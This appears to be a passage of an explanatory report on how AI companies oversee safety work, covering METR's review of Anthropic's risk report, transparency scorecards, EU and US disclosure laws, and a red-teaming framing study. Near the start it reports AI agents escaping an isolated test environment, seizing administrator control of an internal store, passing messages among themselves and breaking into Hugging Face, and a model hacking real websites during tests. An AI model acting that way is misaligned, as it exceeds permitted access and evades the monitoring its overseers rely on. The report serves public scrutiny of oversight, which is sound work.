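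METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's companion report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but it depends on someone noticing and reporting any incident.

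Anthropic also relied on its staff's judgement to decide how capable its models were. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, so it based its finding about automated research mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR noted this in its separate review of that part of the risk report. The employees knew the models well, but they worked for the company whose risk they were helping to assess.

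By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), doubted Anthropic's argument that occasional automated monitoring would reveal a model that was behaving very badly. As evidence, he wrote that the model had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three of them. Rep. Casar's office describes the 141,006 as the runs Anthropic reviewed, so fewer may have had open internet access. The three hacks went unnoticed when they happened.

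Casar's office also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger. The answer would help outsiders judge how far to trust a system that relies on employees' reports, because it would show whether Anthropic's staff had missed the problem or someone had raised it without effect.

### When the alarm goes off

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full timeline of how the company's incident responders handled a series of warnings. It describes how agents taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve the test. Before that, agents had been using a shared software store inside OpenAI to leave messages for one another.

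An internal team saw some of this messaging and some forbidden internet access around 26 May 2026. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The store failed under heavy agent activity on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

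OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in and a day after a new alarm at OpenAI. It then began containment and told Hugging Face. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage.

As at Tumbler Ridge, people looked at a warning and decided against stronger action. But the on-call staff on 27 June seem to have known things that did not reach their superiors. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

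OpenAI has since changed the rules. It had long used software to monitor its internal coding agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it paid less attention to training runs and tests, where the trouble began. It is now extending this monitoring and aims to cover every setting in which a model can use tools. When the software finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

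That last rule may be the most important change. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But on 27 June its responders had received an alarm, correctly traced it to the agents, and let the run continue. An earlier page would have helped little if they had made the same decision again. Under the new rule, responders have to pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false. The June alarm was real, so they would have had to pause the run.

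The rule is also demanding. In the earlier case, OpenAI took two and a half hours from the start of human review to stop the agent that had reached an outside chatbot. Whether responders can regularly act within 30 minutes depends on how many are on call, how many alerts they get, and whether they know the systems well enough to judge an alert at night. OpenAI does not disclose any of this in its description of the new process. It is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, but that would not help if a responder answers and misjudges the danger.

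Responders' authority is also partly unsettled. OpenAI says paged responders may end experiments, but it still plans to clarify who decides to pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It is also developing the severity levels that would require escalation. Until that work is finished, a responder who wants to shut down an expensive training run may have the formal power to do so but not know whether managers will back the decision.

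OpenAI's new protocol for incidents involving misaligned models has four parts, and none of them is a drill. OpenAI's plan does include automated probes that regularly test whether its technical controls work. These could show that an alarm goes off when it should, but testing the responders would also require observing what they do next. OpenAI could test this by replaying the evidence from 27 June to on-call staff who did not know the case and counting how many stopped the run.

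Anthropic's published response times also need to be read with care. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. But the contractors had already had this access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with the bioweapon filters off. The responders acted quickly once they were told, but Anthropic's monitoring should have alerted them sooner.

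## What outside scorecards find

Companies decide what to put in their own system cards. Outside scorecards apply the same questions to every company, so readers can more easily see what each one has left out. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published one such scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) For the latest edition, in December 2025, the researchers asked companies about the pay and conditions of the people who make their training data. A company could earn the point for this question by saying that it didn't know.

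### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use after release. The index awards points for disclosure, so a company that gave full details of poor pay would score higher than one that paid its workers well but didn't disclose it.

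The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven sent in reports, and the researchers compiled six more, including Anthropic's, from public documents. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, though one company that declined to take part said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for such firms.

Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The average score at that stage was about 31, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was therefore roughly 0.75, which suggests that the criteria are fairly clear.

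Each company then saw its scores and had a week to reply. Many exchanged long emails with the researchers or met them online. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

For the six reports they compiled themselves, the researchers also had an AI agent search the companies' websites. It found information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. But for the resources used to build the model, which include labour, it added at most one indicator per company. The researchers therefore probably missed little published information about data workers.

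The companies' final scores averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies did worse on the 12 indicators about how they acquire data, averaging 31%. Google earned four of those 12 points (33%), Anthropic three (25%) and OpenAI one (8%), for describing its web crawler.

### Three indicators about data workers

Three of the 12 indicators concern new human-generated data, which people write or label specifically for the model. A company has to name its five largest sources of such data by volume and describe the instructions it gives each one. If a vendor manages the workers, the company's instructions to the vendor count. The third indicator, "data laborer practices", covers how the workers at those five sources are paid, where they are, and "what labor protections are in place". A full answer includes a pay figure,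 any country with at least 25% of the workers, and a description of the protections.

These criteria leave some gaps. A company whose workers were spread evenly over five countries would not have to name any of those countries. Ranking sources by volume could also leave out a small set of examples that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. People who only test the finished model fall outside all three indicators because they don't produce data for building it.

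The results for five companies show how differently a company can earn or miss these points:

| Company | Data acquisition (of 12) | Sources | Instructions | Labour practices | What it disclosed about labour practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Says it acquired no new human-generated data |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | In-house team in Israel, paid $60,000 to $150,000 |
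| Writer | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Says it is not aware of its suppliers' practices |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wellbeing standards for vendors, but no pay |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Of the three companies in the table that earned the labour-practices point, only AI21 gave a pay figure. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, AI21's annotators rate answers for bias, toxicity and misinformation, rewrite the poor ones, and compare new versions of the model with old ones. The scorers noted that AI21 had listed no specific labour protections, which the criteria require, but gave it the point anyway. AI21 could also report pay more easily than most companies, because its annotators are one in-house team rather than workers hired through a chain of vendors.

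IBM earned all three points by stating that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data". Its model may still depend on the work of data workers. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists "Scale", presumably the data-labelling vendor Scale AI, among the suppliers from which IBM licenses data. The index's notes cite Scale AI as an example source of new human-generated data, but data that IBM licenses ready-made comes under other indicators, which don't cover the workers.

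IBM also used other companies' models, including Mixtral and Phi, to write training examples, and some of those examples were meant to make IBM's model harmless. Any human judgement that went into those models could influence IBM's model too. Mistral, which makes Mixtral, earned no data-acquisition points for its flagship model, and Microsoft, which makes Phi, declined to take part in the index.

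Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave the most useful account of annotator training. Writer says in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* that annotators working on financial material had to know financial accounting. Those who ranked the model's answers used a structured rubric and received "detailed onboarding and iterative feedback on early rounds". Other people checked data for safety and bias. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed less about how they prepare their raters.

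Writer nevertheless says it doesn't know its suppliers' labour practices. It reports using 20 million pairs of answers to teach the model which answers people prefer. At a minute a pair, it would take people about 333,000 hours to judge them all, or more than 160 years for one person working full time. Writer doesn't say how many of the pairs people judged, or how many people judged them.

Anthropic scored zero on labour practices despite disclosing more about protections than any of the three companies that earned the point. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites one of the contracts that refer to Anthropic's crowd worker standards, a supplier agreement on the company's website. The agreement requires vendors to meet Anthropic's "minimum expectations" for workers' wellbeing but only to "consider implementing" its best practices. The scorers acknowledged that Anthropic had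 given significant information about protections, but withheld the point because it had said nothing about pay.

AFP (2025) reported in October that Anthropic had told journalists it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers. This did not count towards Anthropic's score, because the companies' time to respond to their scores had ended in September and the researchers count only what companies publish themselves. Even if the figure had counted, Anthropic would also have had to say where the workers were.

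Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists all three indicators as "Not disclosed". OpenAI took part voluntarily and had at least four weeks to answer, so it had ample opportunity to describe its raters.

### Points for not knowing

It seems odd that Writer earned a point despite lacking the information, while Anthropic got nothing for a partial answer. Under the general rule, a company that lacks information can earn the point only by naming the party that holds it. Wan and colleagues adopted this rule because companies sometimes depend on others for information, as when a cloud provider knows how much energy a training run used. The criteria for labour practices are looser, and Writer earned its point without naming any supplier.

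Writer's answer is still useful because readers learn that the company doesn't know how its suppliers treat their workers, and so can't vouch for their conditions. But that answer earns the same point as a pay figure, so readers can't tell from the score which of the two a company gave.

Companies can also earn points for information they withhold. If a contract forbids disclosure, Wan and colleagues generally award the point as long as the company clearly explains the restriction. AI21 earned a point this way on what it pays for licensed data, while Anthropic got none because it called the same information proprietary without citing a contract. Neither company disclosed its prices. Because AI companies negotiate their own contracts, a company could agree to a confidentiality clause with a vendor and then earn a point by citing it.

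### Testers, reviewers and incident responders

Another indicator is whether a company names the outside parties it has contracted to evaluate a model's risks. Five of the 13 companies did: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not. Readers who know the name can look up the organisation's record and perhaps find out how much of its income comes from AI companies. But they can't learn from the name alone how many people did the testing, how many hours they worked or what expertise they had.

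None of the 100 indicators covers the qualifications, training or workload of red-teamers, reviewers or incident responders. The closest ones cover how and how often a company enforces its usage policy, and whether it discloses misuse and security incidents. The researchers also ask for an organisation chart of the staff who develop and release the model, which only AI21, IBM and Writer provided. Such a chart might show whether safety staff report to the people in charge of the launch.

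The index records a loss of information about OpenAI's reviewers. For the 2024 edition, OpenAI's disclosure came from the GPT-4 system card, which described reviewers who checked that automated filters were blocking the right content and studied how people used the system. The card also listed the penalties for repeat offenders, from warnings to bans. A year later, Wan and colleagues found little on enforcement in OpenAI's o3 system card beyond a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image. OpenAI described human review more fully in O'Leary's letter, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

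### Has disclosure declined?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed both the questions and the group of companies. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Four companies were new to the index, and they averaged about 22.

The nine companies scored in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of six points instead of 17. IBM gained 31 points, partly by following the researchers' sample answers closely, while the other eight lost about ten on average, with Meta losing 29. Some of the decline is real, since companies withheld facts they had disclosed before, such as Meta's instructions for creating data.

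Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, and the gap was widest on the resources used to build the model. This may have lowered Anthropic's score, but OpenAI wrote its own report and still earned fewer points for data acquisition than Anthropic.

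It is especially hard to tell whether companies have become more open about data workers. Earlier editions had a separate group of indicators on data labour, and the abstract of *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) mentions one on wages. A company that disclosed wages but not locations could therefore earn partial credit. Since 2025, a single point has covered pay, location and protections. The 2024 scores in this area were also inflated, because several companies had added disclosures stating that they used no human labour to create training data.

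The scores are also ageing. The December 2025 edition, still the latest on the index's website in late July 2026, covers models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, including o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Companies have released several generations of models since.

### Ratings of safety and of vendors

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, relies more on expert judgement. Companies can describe how they manage risk in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), and a panel of independent experts considers the answers when it evaluates their safety efforts. Unlike a scorer awarding points for disclosure, the panel can take into account that a detailed answer describes a weak practice. It still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

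Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, rates the firms that supply the workers. Its *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025) assesses pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation at 16 online work platforms, including data annotation services. In a separate study, Fairwork (2025) examined the data-work firm HITL, which changed some of its policies and practices in response. Such changes benefit workers more directly than a point awarded for disclosure. However, the ratings cover only fair treatment, so a platform could do well on all five principles and still supply people who know nothing about biological weapons.

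To judge a particular AI model by Fairwork's ratings, a reader also has to know which vendors worked on it. Anthropic told the transparency index that it uses "a variety of third party data generation vendors" and called further details proprietary. Journalists have named some of the vendors. AFP reports that Anthropic works with the data-labelling company Surge AI. But a reader would also need to know what share of the work each vendor did and whether that work included safety testing.

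## What the law requires companies to disclose

Companies can decline to take part in the transparency index, as Microsoft did, and few laws require them to disclose anything about the people whose work supports their safety claims. The most detailed of these laws, the European Union's Digital Services Act, covers content moderators, who decide whether to remove material or close accounts. OpenAI's reviewers do this job when they ban a ChatGPT user. Other rules cover people who test models, employees who report dangers, and people who find work through online platforms.

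| Rule | Who it binds | What it requires them to disclose about workers | Who receives it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Most online services in the EU, except small firms | Training and assistance for moderators | The public | February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 42(2) | Very large online platforms | Number of moderators by language; their qualifications, training and support | The public | Four months after designation |
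| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers that sign it | Resources given to testers; outside evaluators' reports | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Role of outside evaluators | The public | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar developers | Much the same as in California | The public | January 2027 |
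| EU Platform Work Directive | Online labour platforms with workers in the EU | Number of workers, contract terms, hours and income | Authorities and workers' representatives | December 2026 |

### Moderators under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 applies to almost every online service that stores or passes on users' content. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, each service has to report on its moderation at least once a year. The report must include the "measures taken to provide training and assistance" to moderators, but it does not have to include the number of moderators.

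Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, adds duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these as either very large online platforms or very large online search engines. Both must report every six months and give user numbers for each country (paragraphs 1 and 3). Only the platforms must also publish the number of moderators for each official EU language, with their qualifications, language skills, training and support (paragraph 2).

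The European Commission reads the article in the same way. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which contains the templates for these reports, marks the staffing rows "Only for VLOPs" (very large online platforms). It marks the rows on user numbers "Only for VLOPs and VLOSEs", which adds very large online search engines. A search engine can therefore leave the staffing rows blank.

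The templates require platforms to count their own moderators separately from those of outside firms, and to give the total in full-time equivalents, so two half-time moderators count as one. A moderator counts towards a language only if they understand it at upper-intermediate level or better. Someone who qualifies in three languages counts in all three, so adding up the figures for each language overstates the total. Platforms must also describe the type, frequency and content of moderators' training, and the mental and physical support available to them.

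The required disclosures don't include caseload. Services do report how many measures they took without relying solely on automation, and dividing that number by the number of moderators gives a rough estimate. The estimate leaves out everything moderators reviewed but took no action on, which could be most of their work.

The templates are weakest on the accuracy of human decisions. Services have to report the precision of their automated systems (the share of flagged items that broke the rules) and their recall (the detection rate). For human reviewers, the European Commission says only that services "may also provide" information on accuracy, so a platform could complete every required field without revealing how often its moderators are wrong.

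The Commission has also made the Article 15 duty easy to overlook. It reserved the only box about moderators' training for very large platforms, although Article 15 requires other services to report on training too. Those services have to report it elsewhere, perhaps in the general account of their moderation, but the instructions for that box don't mention training.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

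The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to publish how many moderators work on ChatGPT, which languages they know or what qualifications they have. Article 15 still requires it to report on their training, and it will now have to do so every six months instead of once a year.

On the same day, the European Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms. Because of the difference in category, Roblox will have to publish its moderator numbers and OpenAI will not, even though ChatGPT has more users. According to the Commission, ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU and Roblox has 46.6 million.

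*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that platform law protects companies from liability for content their users upload. Applying it to a chatbot would have implied that the model's answers were someone else's material. That is a sensible reason not to call ChatGPT a platform, but it has no bearing on whether the public should know who reviews dangerous conversations. The EU could extend the staffing paragraph to search engines without changing who is liable for a chatbot's answers.

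News reports differ on when the new duties begin. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a deadline at the end of November but also says that OpenAI has four months, which would end in late December. The later date fits the Act, under which the duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) also gives a deadline at the end of December. OpenAI's first report under the stricter rules should then be due by about the end of February 2027.

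It is less clear how far the designation applies beyond search. The 159.1 million figure includes only people who use ChatGPT's search features, and by early November the Commission had not published the text of its decision. Stan, citing Politico, writes that the designation largely does not cover ordinary conversation. For example, asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

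Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the Commission has more room to cover ChatGPT's chat function. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Act also requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is one of these. For reviewers, whether chat is covered may matter more than the category of the designation, because much of their most serious work involves chat. A user can describe plans for violence over several days without ever searching the web, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker may have done.

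If it is covered, regulators could learn about reviewers in other ways. OpenAI has to assess risks to public security and to people's physical and mental well-being, and consider how its moderation systems affect those risks. The Act lists changing the resources for moderation as one possible remedy. OpenAI also has to keep the documents supporting its assessments for three years and give them to the Commission on request.

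An independent auditor must check OpenAI's compliance at least once a year, at OpenAI's expense. The auditor cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, and cannot have sold OpenAI other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months. OpenAI has to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. METR had to rely on what Anthropic chose to supply, but an auditor under the Act could ask for the records behind a statement about training. The audit report will be public, though OpenAI can remove confidential material from the public version if it sends the full version to regulators. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

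### What moderation reports reveal

Meta's Facebook and Instagram have been subject to the staffing rule for several years. INACH, a network of organisations that oppose online hate, has compiled figures from Meta's reports for 2024 and 2025. Across both services, Meta had 212 reviewers for English, 154 for Dutch, 63 for Czech, 56 for Croatian, 39 for Danish and six for Estonian. INACH notes that reviewers in languages such as English may also handle content from outside the EU.

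Readers can use these numbers to spot thin cover. If the six Estonian reviewers each work 40 hours a week, they work 240 hours in total. A week has 168 hours, so an average of about 1.4 reviewers are on duty at any time, before allowing for holidays and illness. An urgent threat written in Estonian at night may have to wait, or go to someone who reads it in translation.

Comparisons between languages need more care. Denmark has about six million people and Croatia fewer than four million, yet Meta reported more reviewers for Croatian than for Danish. This may mean that Danish users get worse coverage, that Croatian reviewers also read posts from Bosnia and Serbia, whose languages are very similar, or that Danes post more in English. A reader could use Meta's figures to find a shortage of staff but not to judge the quality of their work.

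OpenAI has given less information, although it has reported under the Act since 2024. In its report for that year, OpenAI said people "trained on our Usage Policies" typically found the violations that could lead to account closure. Internal experts regularly reviewed these people's performance and gave more training where they saw patterns of inaccuracy. People also checked samples of the automated systems' decisions and handled appeals from users whose accounts OpenAI had closed.

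This account is more useful than O'Leary's letter because it describes a way to find and correct mistakes. It also suggests that OpenAI has some data on its reviewers' accuracy. But OpenAI did not give an error rate, the number of reviewers or the length of their training. In the same part of the report, OpenAI said its moderation software had improved by 42% on an internal test, but readers had no way to tell whether the reviewers were also improving.

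"Trained on our Usage Policies" also doesn't specify what the reviewers learned. Their training might not have covered police referrals, since OpenAI decides on those separately from account closures.

OpenAI put its official disclosures for 2025 in the Commission's spreadsheets and added a short guide, the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Moderators' training appears in the guide only as part of the definition of "measures", which awkwardly groups it with actions that restrict content or access. The guide shows that OpenAI's reporting covers the main ChatGPT chat interface as well as search, so OpenAI could describe the reviewers of ordinary conversations in these reports, whatever the Commission decides about the scope of the designation.

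Anthropic also reports under the Act, which covers parts of Claude.ai. In the overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company explains that classifiers detect violations and that human trainers review Claude's answers during training. It doesn't give the number of trainers or describe how they prepare. Anthropic adds that the Commission's templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. This is fair, because the Commission designed them for services where the main problem is what users post, and they have no place to report on people who help shape a model's answers.

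A simple outside test can sometimes reveal more than a company's description. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, set up a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted 20 reports of harmful content through OpenAI's EU reporting system. OpenAI responded to only one, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The sample is small and comes from one account, and a reviewer may have read a report without replying. Still, the test measured something a user would notice, and OpenAI could run a larger version itself.

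### Testers under the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign and follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that could cause harm on a large scale and includes a standard for the expertise of the people who test them.

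Under the code, an evaluation team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk it is testing for. A tester could qualify, for example, with a relevant doctorate or an equivalent record in research or engineering, by having designed a published or widely used test for the risk, or with three years' work in a directly relevant field. The biologists and chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 would probably qualify, but many of the crowd workers who do "safety evaluation" for Anthropic probably would not. However, the standard applies to the team that evaluates the model, and a company may not count crowd workers as part of that team.

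The code also requires companies to give testers enough time, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks. SecureBio submitted its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on the 15th working day from when it first received access, counting that day. This shows how release schedules can shorten the time outside testers get, even at a company that has signed the code. It does not show that OpenAI broke its commitment, because the 20 days are only an example and OpenAI also did its own testing.

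Companies have to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company searched early enough for outside evaluators but found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable for a new kind of risk, but how the company searches matters, because if it offers poor terms or too little time, it might find that no suitable evaluator wants the job.

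The AI Office learns much more than the public does. Companies send it a full report on the model, describing the access and resources they gave testers, along with any reports from outside evaluators. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies can remove commercially sensitive details from the summary. The AI Office might therefore know that a team had too little time to test a model, which someone reading the system card wouldn't know.

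The code does not set comparable standards for raters or for the reviewers who read users' conversations. Their work matters to the safety of the finished model, but it doesn't count as model evaluation under the code.

### Whistleblowers in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to disclose how many safety workers they employ, or those workers' qualifications, training or workload.

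Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections could help an incident responder who thinks a training run should stop but cannot persuade a manager.

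The protection is narrow. It covers employees, so it would probably not help a rater who works for a vendor or as an independent contractor. It also depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The OpenAI employees who wanted to warn the Canadian police about one user would have had difficulty showing that their concern met that definition. California's general whistleblower law might have helped them, but it was not written for such decisions.

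Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish similar information to SB 53 but, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower section, so workers there have to rely on the state's general labour law. Since 2022 that law has also protected many independent contractors, which makes it more useful to safety workers than SB 53 in this respect.

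The EU's Whistleblower Directive extends further down the supply chain, protecting people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It applies to reports of breaches of the AI Act, so a rater at a vendor could be covered, but only if the rater knew enough about the AI company's duties to recognise a breach. That would be difficult for someone like Katya, who was never told which company would use her work.

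### Workers on online labour platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers platforms that use automated systems to manage people working in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Some vendors that supply raters to AI companies fit this description, though a traditional outsourcing firm with its own offices and managers might not.

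These platforms have to tell national authorities and workers' representatives how many people regularly work through them, on what kind of contract and under what terms. The directive also covers average hours and income. These are some of the facts that Anthropic and OpenAI left out of their answers to the transparency index. However, the platforms don't have to publish them, and they report on all their work together, so an authority could learn what workers earn on average without learning what they earn for testing a particular model.

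A platform must also tell workers if it uses automated systems to monitor them or to make decisions about hiring, pay or access to tasks, and a person must make any decision to close an account. If Katya had done her job from an EU country, these rules could have entitled her to an explanation of how the AI interview and the monitoring software affected her, though they would not have entitled her to know who "the client" was.

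The directive does not protect data workers outside the EU, such as those in Egypt, even when the model they help to train is sold in Europe.

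## Experiments on what changes the quality of the work

Laws and scorecards cover different facts about safety workers, such as their languages, qualifications or pay. The more one of these affects what the workers find, the more a reader of a system card needs to know it. Researchers have measured some of these effects, though often on tasks that only resemble safety work.

### Instructions for red-teamers

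Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them, and software did so in the other 190. The instructions and set-ups varied along 13 dimensions:

| Dimension | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Domain | Any harmful behaviour, or one area such as medicine |
| Length of instructions | One line to several hundred words |
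| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, a brief gloss, or detailed categories |
| Expertise | No requirement, up to licensed professionals |
| Target | A simple chat window, up to a working agent |
| Activity guidelines | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethical limits |
| Role | Attacking only, or also judging and reporting |
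| Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a score during the attack |
| Format | Free-form reports, or a fixed template |
| Time and resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks |
| Timing | Everyone at once, or each person alone |
| Incentives | $38 for a brief session, up to $2,000 for experts; sometimes prizes |

Two teams that test the same model for the same harm may therefore work from very different instructions. Readers often can't tell whether they did, because some organisations withhold their instructions to prevent misuse and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

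To see how much the wording of instructions matters, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises. These came from Anthropic, Meta, the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and KAIST, a South Korean university. A model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried each one on five openly available models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. A separate model judged which had succeeded.

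| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The researchers deliberately varied only one of these properties, the level of detail in the instructions. Its overall effect was small, but it had opposite effects on different types of harm. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, physical attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and 5.3% with specific ones, probably because naming a severe danger made the model refuse. A company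 could therefore get a reassuring result by asking its red-teamers to attempt the specific harms that the model has learned to refuse.

The figures for examples and definitions are larger, but the evidence for them is weaker. Only the Anthropic and UK texts included examples, and only the Meta and UK texts defined harm. Since the UK text did both, the two comparisons mostly contrast Anthropic's text with Meta's. The averages imply that attacks based on Anthropic's text succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's. Any other difference between the two documents could explain that gap, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge.

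Overall, the kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of model to attack. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. But the four properties in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Feffer and colleagues call a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable", which seems too strong, because a reader can still learn that some attacks worked. But the reader can't compare two companies, or two models from one company, without knowing whether the instructions changed as well.

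All the attackers in this experiment were models, so the results apply to people only by inference. Language models are unusually sensitive to the wording and even the formatting of a prompt. A human red-teamer can ask what an instruction means, ignore it, or get bored and try something else. The researchers found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more capable model as the attacker, but this doesn't show whether the patterns hold for people. They present their simulations as a reason to run such studies with people, not as a substitute.

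There is some evidence that a short instruction can change the judgement of trained people. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. Prompting them to think about accuracy protected them from this mistake. Judging headlines is very different from attacking a chatbot, but the result suggests that instructions can still matter for experienced professionals.

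### Expertise and background

Companies tend to present experts as an improvement on crowdworkers, and the two groups sometimes judge differently. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), both groups rated conversations on 21 aspects of empathy, and the crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18. This may be because crowdworkers give a speaker credit for good intentions, while experts judge what the speaker wrote. If crowdworkers rated a chatbot's replies to distressed users the same way, their scores would make it look better than experts thought it was.

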